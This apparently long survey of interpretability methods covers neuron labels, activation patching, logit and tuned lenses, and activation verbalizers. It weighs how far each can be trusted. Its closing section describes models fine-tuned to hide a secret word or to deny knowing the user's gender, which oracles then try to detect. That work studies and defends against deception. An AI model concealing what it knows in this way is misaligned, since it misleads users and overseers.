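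A year later, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and made a broader complaint. They called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and said many papers showcased a few highly successful applications of a method, often on toy models. This can make a method look better than it is, and it can steer the field toward methods that explain only simple things, since those make the best examples. Räuker and colleagues accepted that a good example can illustrate an idea, but they wanted researchers to test their methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to say when a method works only in limited cases.

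### 2023: Labels written by GPT-4

OpenAI then published an explanation for every neuron in a model, good or bad. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-4 sees texts on which the neuron is highly active, with the neuron's value at each token, and writes a short label such as "days of the week".
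2. GPT-4 sees only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's value at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity. The average was only about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. It highlighted more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and cautioned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text.

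Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from this top group. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit it, put the words into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected words that activated the neuron and checked whether they fit the label. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

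Of the words that fit a label, 64% activated the neuron (the label's precision). Of the words that activated the neuron, 50% fit the label (its recall). The labels still did much better than labels paired with random neurons, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.00 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

The original scoring missed these errors because of how it sampled text. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. According to Huang and colleagues, the score came from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The first five don't contain the mistake, because the neuron is silent on "2001". If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, the chance that it appears in any of the five random texts is

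1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

So the label would almost always get a perfect score. Only a search for "2001" would reveal the mistake, much as Wason's students needed to try a set of numbers that broke their own rule.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the values of selected neurons with those from a run on a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random on most tasks, with a small advantage for numbers. Neurons chosen by a simple correlation with the relevant words had a much larger effect. This suggests that the labels missed neurons that affect the answer, and that the weak result was not only because a network may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

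Later work addressed false positives. EleutherAI points out that the original scoring favors labels that are too broad. If a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" covers every case that activates the unit, but also many that don't. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test labels for neurons in image models by generating new pictures from each label and checking whether they activate the neuron. On one network, pictures generated from six earlier methods' labels did so 45% to 58% of the time, compared with about 86% for their own method. Part of that gain is expected because their method uses this same check to discard bad labels. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that evaluations by crowdworkers still typically cover only the inputs that activate a neuron most.

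### 2023 and 2024: Can an intervention mislead too?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a value inside the model and watching the output can also create an illusion of understanding, even though nobody has to interpret a list of examples.

The method in question is *activation patching*. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save part of its internal state, and insert that part into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the part seems to hold the location. A finer version replaces only the component along one direction v, a list of numbers with length one:

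patched h = h + (p′ − p) · v

Here h is the activation in the current run, p is its component along v, and p′ is the same component in the other run. To find v, researchers often use *distributed alignment search*, which searches for the direction whose patch changes the output in the intended way.

A tiny network that copies its input x shows what can go wrong. Its three internal numbers equal x, 0 and x. The output is the third number plus twice the second, and the first has no effect. For an input of 1, the numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching in a value from a run with input 5, along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the numbers to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

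This is the right answer for an input of 5, so the direction appears to carry the signal, but the patch did not change the third number, which normally carries it. The patch took a difference from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and wrote it into the second, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a *dormant pathway*.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right next word is "Mary", and the patch was supposed to make the model say "John". The researchers searched for a direction in two places at layer 8. One was the MLP, a block inside the layer that adds to the residual stream, and the other was the residual stream itself. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Is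 This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, report these effects:

| What they patched | Drop in preference for "Mary" | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The entire MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

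At 100% the model has no preference between the names on average, and above that it prefers the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion, because it loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the output is removed, and because patching the whole MLP does not have the intended effect at all. They concede that it is hard to say what the "true" explanation of a network is, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

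Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the effects it describes as facts about how networks distribute information, which an interpretability method should be able to discover. They applied the test from the table to the third number in the tiny network, a direction everyone agrees is genuine. Part of that direction counts as "ignored" because changes in the second and third numbers can cancel in the output. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

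By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If the remaining part is first rescaled to length one, both directions keep their full effect and the test can't distinguish them. These failures are a good reason not to rely on the test alone, but the patch along the misleading direction still doesn't describe how the network normally copies its input.

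Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They repeated the GPT-2 search and got nearly the same rates, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. A drop in preference can look large even when the model's behavior stays the same. For example, if the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, that counts as a drop of about 50% on this measure. They also criticize an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction fitted this way may only force one particular answer.

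The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether an effect that the model does not show on ordinary inputs should count as part of its structure. Makelov and colleagues' standard is more useful for someone who wants to know what a model was doing in a particular conversation. But the reply is right that a direction should work on examples that were not used to find it.

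The dispute ended in some cooperation. Atticus Geiger, who wrote the reply with Wu, is also an author of the conference version. That version adds that the problem seems worst when researchers overfit to a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch, and checking more than the final output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its own patching experiments.

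### From examples to sentences

Most of these lessons apply to readouts. A striking readout in a paper is a selected example, like a top-ten list, and a random sample of readouts from the same decoder would show how typical it is. A word that seems to mark suspicion in coding tasks may mark something else in medical questions, as neuron 221 did when the text changed. Interventions on readouts, such as the swap of "soccer" and "rugby" in the J-lens experiments, have an advantage over the MLP patches because they take place in the residual stream and because the J-lens directions are averaged over other prompts, rather than found by searching for whatever changes this one answer.

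Vague language is a problem for readouts as well as for neuron labels. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. That might work for neurons that detect dates, but "the model suspects a test" seems hard to write as a program without first deciding what it means.

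A readout is also harder to check than a neuron label. The label "days of the week" implies that the neuron will be active for Thursday, which anyone with the model can test. A readout such as "this feels like a constructed scenario" describes a single activation, so an analyst must first work out what it implies about other cases.

The biggest difference is that a verbalizer interprets the activation before any person sees the result. Someone shown ten sentences about songs has to interpret them, and a second person can look at the same ten and disagree. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this disagreement, which was highest where there was nothing to find. GPT-4's labels already hid some of the interpreting, but people could still read the texts behind a label. When a verbalizer writes that the model suspects a test, it has already turned the activation's numbers into a meaning. Two readers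 will probably agree on what the sentence says, but their agreement is no evidence that it is true, because neither of them can read the activation it came from.

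## What does a word in a lens readout show?

Two people looking at the same lens readout can agree that "flower" came first. But the ranking depends on the lens as well as on the activation. Apart from normalization and the tuned lens's offset, every lens scores a token v as

score of v = w_v · (M h)

Here h is the activation, w_v is the token's row in the output matrix W, and M is the lens's translation from a middle layer to the last one. The logit lens uses no translation (M is the identity), the tuned lens learns M, and the J-lens computes M by averaging derivatives. A different M or a longer w_v can change which word ranks first.

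### The logit lens favors some words

The logit lens doesn't translate activations between layers, so using it means assuming that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested this assumption in Pythia 12B by comparing how activations vary at different layers. The patterns were less similar the further apart two layers were, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. If the remaining layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the lens also leaves that vector out.

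The lens is biased toward certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. With an unbiased lens, the two averages would match for every token. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, so the lens typically gave the tokens the model predicts between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of their average probability in the final output. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

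This bias makes it risky to interpret changes across layers as the model revising its answer. If the lens scores a common word too low in the middle layers, that word's score will rise toward the final layers whatever the text is about. One remedy is to subtract the average readout over many prompts, so that only words specific to the current prompt stand out. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* when they decoded calculations that two large models carried out while processing rows of meaningless dots.

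The lens can also just repeat the input. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the token the model had just read. An analyst who finds "poison" in the readout at the word "poison" in such a model learns nothing about how the model processes that word.

### A trained lens can run ahead of the model

The tuned lens has much less of this bias, but it learns M by matching the model's final output, so its readout can include results that the middle layer doesn't yet contain. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example of a middle layer that contains "basketball". A learned translation estimates what the last layer will contain, including whatever later layers usually compute from "basketball". The J-lens avoids this because the nudges it measures are too small to set off further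 computation.

Suppose an analyst wants to know at which layer a model works out that a spider has eight legs. A tuned lens could print "eight" at a layer where the activation only encodes "spider", and the analyst would then conclude that the model worked out the answer earlier than it did.

Tuned-lens readouts from early layers also consist mostly of very common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested whether the lens's training causes this by cutting the training updates for the most common token by a factor of 1,000. The token still dominated the early-layer readouts, so the study attributes the pattern to the activations. But a lens trained to predict the next word will tend to output common words whenever an activation contains little information about that word. "The" at layer 3 probably means that the next word is still undetermined, rather than that the model represents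 "the" as a candidate.

### Two decoders for the same activation

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, show how much a readout can depend on the choice of decoder. They studied Huginn-3.5B, which passes its activations through the same four blocks repeatedly before answering. Such a model might reason step by step without writing anything down. They gave it problems like (9 + 8) * 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran the loop 16 times.

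They decoded each activation in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the *coda lens*, first runs the activation through Huginn's coda, two additional blocks that normally process the result of the last loop. These are the top five tokens from one example:

| Activation taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
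| Block 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

An analyst using only the logit lens would conclude that the model works with numbers and loses them at the end of every loop, while through the coda lens the numbers seem to appear at the end of every loop and then vanish. The pattern held over 100 questions. After block 4, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens were numerical, but almost none of the logit lens's were.

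Huginn's design may explain this. The coda normally receives the output of block 4, so the coda lens uses it as intended there but gives it an unusual input after block 1. The logit lens skips the coda, even though block 4's output has to work as input to both the coda and the next loop. "Friendships" therefore probably comes from using the wrong decoder and was not a candidate answer in the model's computation.

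Lu and colleagues looked for hidden reasoning by applying each lens to a block where it gave readable results. They selected 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, such as 2 * 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result 6 should rise in the ranking before the answer 7. With both lenses, the two numbers rose quickly and together. Their order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples, and the researchers could not explain why.

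So what each block appeared to contain depended almost entirely on the decoder, but the failure to find separate steps did not. Lu and colleagues still do not rule out hidden reasoning, and they had decoded only the last token position. Intermediate results can appear at other positions, as Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, where they trained small looped models on chains of simple operations. In one design, the logit lens recovered every intermediate result at the position where the model gives its answer, and did poorly at the other positions they checked. In another, the results appeared one after another along the input, so an analyst who decoded only the last position would have missed the steps. Swapping activations between runs confirmed both patterns.

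### Do multilingual models think in English?

The longest-running dispute about lens readouts concerns language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quote a news story's claim that a chatbot "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment. They tested the idea on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The model answered 花, the Chinese word for "flower", but in the middle layers the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" first. The researchers repeated this with 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. Neither version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near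 the end. A fill-in-the-blank task showed the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's.

Careful word choice was necessary because many tokens belong to several languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not separate Japanese from Chinese tokens because the two languages share many characters, so it reported only two categories, English and non-English.

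At least three explanations fit the result:

- *English pivot.* The model converts the word into English, works with it and translates the answer.
- *English-leaning concepts.* The model represents the meaning in a form that all its languages share, and this form is closer to the English output vector than to the Chinese one.
- *Vector length.* The shared form is equally close to both, but the English token scores higher because its output vector is longer.

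Wendler and colleagues chose the second. In the largest model, only a small part of each activation lined up with the output vectors of any language until about layer 70 of 80. The logit lens doesn't detect the rest, which could include a "concept space" that is not English, but this measurement can't show what it contains. They avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final Chinese word, which would have removed the English stage they were looking for.

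#### Longer vectors, higher scores

Nanda raised vector length as a possible problem for multilingual results of this kind. A score is a product of two lengths and an angle:

w_v · x = ‖w_v‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(angle between them)

where x is the translated activation. In the largest Llama-2 model, x has a length of about 90 after normalization, and the output vectors have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose "flower" and 花 both have a cosine of 0.1 with x, but the English vector is one standard deviation longer than average and the Chinese one is one standard deviation shorter. Their scores are

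90 × 1.75 × 0.1 ≈ 15.8 and 90 × 1.29 × 0.1 ≈ 11.6

After the softmax, "flower" is about 60 times as probable as 花, although the activation points equally toward both. The example shows that vector length can matter a great deal, but not that the vectors for English words are longer.

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured lengths in newer models to find out why chatbots sometimes switch to the wrong language. It reports the share of each group's tokens that are among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. If length were unrelated to language, each share would be about 5%.

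| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin script | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Vector length could help explain why English beats Chinese in Gemma, but much less so in Llama-3.1, and in Qwen it would favor Chinese. The table can't explain why English would beat French or German, which also use Latin script. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors, the reverse of what Nanda suspected. These results don't settle the question for Llama-2. A direct test would be to divide each score by the length of the token's vector and check whether English still comes first. Zhang and colleagues divided the scores this way in Qwen3-8B at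 a point where it was about to switch languages by mistake, and the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. Nanda thinks the models probably do represent things in English by default, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

#### Evidence from changing the activations

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) conclude that they do. They had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readout. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs were more likely to appear in English than grammatical words.

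These figures share the weaknesses of the logit lens, so the researchers also added a direction for a topic, such as animals, to the activations while the model wrote in a language other than English. Directions computed from English sentences worked better than directions computed from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the representation were language-neutral, directions from all languages would have worked equally well. But the models know English best, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all languages share.

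Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether concepts are tied to a language at all. They first ran Llama-2-7B on two prompts. One asked it to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the last activation from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time:

- Copying at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model answered "lemon" in Chinese.
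- Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it answer "lemon" in Italian.
- Copying at later layers made it answer "book" in Italian.

The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept. For the main test, the researchers averaged activations for the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation were specific to its language, the average should have been a confusing mixture. Instead, the model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than it did with an activation from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this increase. The result held in several other models.

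This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation of simple concepts, but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If Llama-2 turned every foreign word into English internally, the average would combine five versions of the same English word, which the model could translate just as easily.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct intervention. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered "big" in Chinese, while the J-lens also listed the English "big". When the researchers swapped the directions for the English words "big" and "long", Claude answered "long" in Chinese, so the model uses something in these directions. But as Nanda points out, the vectors for an English word and its translation probably have much in common, so the swap could work by changing what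 they share. He repeated the multilingual tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, with Chinese tokens as a comparison, and considers them a successful replication.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate language from content. Qian and Scherrer copied activations from translations that a model did well into translations that it did badly, using either the same sentence or an unrelated one. In Gemma-3-4B, copying at layer 16 switched the output to English equally well in both cases, so it transferred the language but not the meaning. From layer 17, copying from the same sentence worked better. The change was clearest in a reading test, where accuracy with a matching activation rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With an activation from another question, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. For most other target languages,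 copying switched the output only around layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 an English default. However, the activations they copied to switch the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The copying therefore shows that a request for English takes effect at an earlier layer than requests for most other languages. The evidence that English is also active when nobody asks for it comes more from their logit-lens results, which agree with the copying results but are open to the objection about vector length.

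Other languages also influence how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language, and measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on scales such as red versus white. Adding the second language shifted the concepts' positions more than they varied between repeated English-only training runs. If every training language reshapes the shared space, that space is neither purely English nor fully language-neutral. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) still describes the evidence for language-neutral representations as mixed.

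On balance, the view that the model's concepts lean toward English fits these experiments best. The readouts alone could not have shown this, and the results can be explained without assuming that the model composes an English sentence and then translates it. If a lens shows "flower" in the middle of a Chinese conversation, that is reasonable evidence that the model is representing the concept of a flower, but weak evidence that it is working in English.

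### What the J-lens improves

The J-lens gives readable results at earlier layers than the logit lens, and the two agree closely in the last few. According to Nanda, comparisons in the J-lens paper's appendix show that most of this advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" at once, even though the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". When Anthropic's researchers restricted the J-lens to effects on a single token, it did only slightly better than the logit lens. They add that this version still looked better to them in earlier layers, and that their scores may not capture the difference.

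Where the logit lens already works, the gain can be small. Brauer and colleagues used both lenses on DeepSeek V3 as it added two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. For each number and for the sum, both lenses gave the clearest reading at the same layer and position, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other. In Nanda's own replication of the paper's tests, those on multilingual prompts and typing errors succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in his setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

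The paper calls the J-lens "an imperfect tool" that captures the model's working concepts only approximately and incompletely. The directions it can name account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, even when up to about 25 of them are combined. The researchers argue that this small part matters most for what a model can report and reason with, but a J-lens readout clearly doesn't list everything in the activation. Their interventions on number words often failed, and they could not tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions that don't match the number tokens. A concept may therefore be present even when its word is missing from a readout.

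Because the lens shows only single tokens, its results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思, roughly "what meaning". Nanda and two colleagues found this token and similar ones in J-lens readouts of puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry whose genre was unclear. Nanda suspects that English-centered models contain the same kind of signal, but a lens couldn't show it without a token for it. The researchers don't yet know whether the phrase reflects an attempt to work out the meaning or only confusion.

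Nanda expects "many false positives", either from the method or from people misreading it, and would like data on how often they occur. He recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses.

### One token at the top

Suppose an analyst knows only that "flower" is the top token at layer 50. This supports the geometric claim that the activation, after the lens translates it, scores higher with the output vector for "flower" than with any other in the vocabulary. "Flower" could rank first because the activation encodes flowers, because the lens favors that token, or because the token's vector is long.

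Testing more prompts can help show whether a word appears because the activation carries its meaning or because of a fixed preference for certain tokens. In the experiment by Wendler and colleagues, different French words led to their own English translations, such as "flower" for "fleur". This is good evidence that the activation carries the meaning, because a fixed preference would favor the same words every time.

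## Does a generated description report the model's state or only its input?

A verbalizer, unlike a lens, can draw on facts learned in its own training. If it answers that the currency of the United States is the dollar, the answer may come from that training instead of the activation. Li and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to test whether verbalizers' apparent successes require any privileged information.

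### Answering without the activation

They began with a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. It asks for six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or the constellation a star belongs to. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. They also gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activation. The score of such a model is a *text-only baseline*. These are the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and verbalizer:

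| Fact | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a model that only read the text. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it got credit if any of its 32 outputs contained the answer. Its average rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the jobs one after another, still below the baseline. The text-only model also came first with Ministral-8B.

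The trained verbalizer beat the text-only baseline significantly on the two questions about athletes. This could be because the text-only model tends to give longer replies, and an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens.

A tie was likely because the text-only model is a copy of the target, with the same stored facts, and it receives the entire input. Even a verbalizer that read activations perfectly could have done little better. The result therefore shows a limitation of the benchmark, which can't distinguish reading "dollar" in an activation from recalling it from the weights. It doesn't show that the activation lacks the fact or that the verbalizer failed to read it. Li and colleagues conclude only that the task does not require privileged information.

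### Rebuilding the text first

A verbalizer isn't given the input text, so it can use that text only if the activations preserve it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15.

The inverter rebuilt texts nearly perfectly when it had the activations of all tokens, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. The inverter often preserved a sentence's structure but not its details. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

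An ordinary Llama model then answered the benchmark questions from the rebuilt texts alone. It averaged 0.64 with texts rebuilt from all the activations, the same as the trained verbalizer, and at best 0.31 with texts rebuilt from a single activation. Patchscopes had reached 0.38 with 32 outputs per source layer, but only about 0.10 with one output from layer 15. On athletes' positions, the trained verbalizer scored 0.68 and inversion at most 0.58, which contradicts the paper's claim that inversion always wins when both methods use layer 15.

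This experiment shows that a verbalizer could get its answers by recovering the input text, but it doesn't show that verbalizers actually do this. An inverter might also add "dollar" to the reconstructed text because the activation encodes the dollar. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverters to reproduce the text exactly.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned the same idea into a method. Their system rebuilds a text from its last activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. It scored 0.46 before a second stage of training, which rewarded rebuilt texts that preserved the answers to questions. All the questions were about the text itself, so the method doesn't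 test for privileged information. But the results show that verbalizers trained to answer questions miss much of what an activation reveals about the input.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

The benchmark fails because the target and the verbalizer contain the same knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a collection of 72 made-up people with six attributes each, such as a country, a favorite sport and a favorite food. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target the text "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer for one of that person's attributes.

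There were three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the invented version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes, with Llama models:

| Version | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
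|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but a model can guess a country such as Pakistan from the name alone. After shuffling, it was right about the country only 3% of the time. The 0.12 for Patchscopes comes mainly from sports and board games, where repeated guessing explains most of its score.

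Li and colleagues also found that, for the shuffled version, the trained verbalizer gave the original country 94% of the time, although the target had just learned a different one. They conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's.

The 94% has another possible explanation. The target started as an ordinary Llama model, which presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before fine-tuning taught it that he was French. That training may have added the new fact without removing the old association. If so, "Pakistan" could be an accurate report of what the activation encodes, even though the target would answer "France" if asked.

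The zeros on the invented version are harder to dismiss, because a verbalizer can't guess an invented answer like "Veloria". Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned these facts, and it completed sentences about the invented people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. This accuracy shows that the facts are in the model's weights, but it doesn't show that they are in the activations the verbalizer received. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sports, and a model might retrieve a favorite sport only when the prompt calls for one. A score of zero could therefore mean either that the verbalizer can't read the fact or that the activation didn't contain it.

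#### Ten possible answers

Researchers can test what an activation contains by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the activation. A probe needs many examples of each answer, so Li and colleagues made a larger version of their invented data, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. This time they also taught the verbalizer facts about 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. The probe averaged 0.25, the LatentQA verbalizer 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. Because the verbalizers now scored above zero, the researchers suggest that a verbalizer may need training on the same kind of data as its target.

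With at most ten possible answers, these scores are not far from chance. A random guess among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, and if a quarter of the people shared one answer, always giving that answer would match the LatentQA verbalizer. Patchscopes had up to 32 chances to be right. If its outputs were independent random guesses among ten answers, at least one would be right with probability

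1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 97%

Training had taught the verbalizer which invented countries and sports exist, but not the facts about the 40 test people. The rise from zero could therefore be the result of guessing from those names. The probe's low score also leaves it unclear how much information about those facts the activations contained.

In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned about the invented world but the target, an ordinary Llama model, had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, about the same as when the target had learned the facts. Guessing may explain these scores too, so they don't prove that the verbalizer recalled the right facts about each person. But every correct answer was an invented word that the target had never learned, so it must have come from the verbalizer.

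A readout can also repeat a claim made in the question. When Li and colleagues asked about New Zealand's currency and incorrectly added that it "must be" the shekel, the trained verbalizer replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint less firmly, the verbalizer corrected them.

Li and colleagues used relatively small models, of about 8 billion parameters, and relied mainly on question answering. They leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful and still consider verbalization promising.

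### Secrets trained into a model

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the model has privileged information, such as a secret fine-tuned into it. Karvonen and colleagues focused on this kind of information when testing activation oracles. They trained each oracle on a model's activations before the model had learned any secret, then used the oracle unchanged on fine-tuned copies of that model.

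One experiment used a rebuilt version of the shuffled PersonaQA dataset with 100 people. In the open-weight models, an untrained verbalizer answered about 5% of open questions correctly, and a fully trained oracle answered about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so 14% is probably better than blind guessing, though a trained oracle may also be better at guessing common answers. A stricter comparison would run the same oracle on the original model, which never learned these facts.

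Karvonen and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that PersonaQA is a fair test. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy, but scored only about 55% on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. The researchers suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly, which would help explain the low scores Li and colleagues found.

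Their other tests used models trained to keep a secret:

- *A secret word.* Each of 20 models gives hints about a word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.
- *The user's gender.* The model acts as if the user had a particular gender but denies knowing it. The oracle was right 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
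- *A hidden instruction.* The model follows an instruction written in base64, a standard encoding of text. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But the instruction is in the prompt, where anyone can decode it, so this result is weaker evidence of privileged information.

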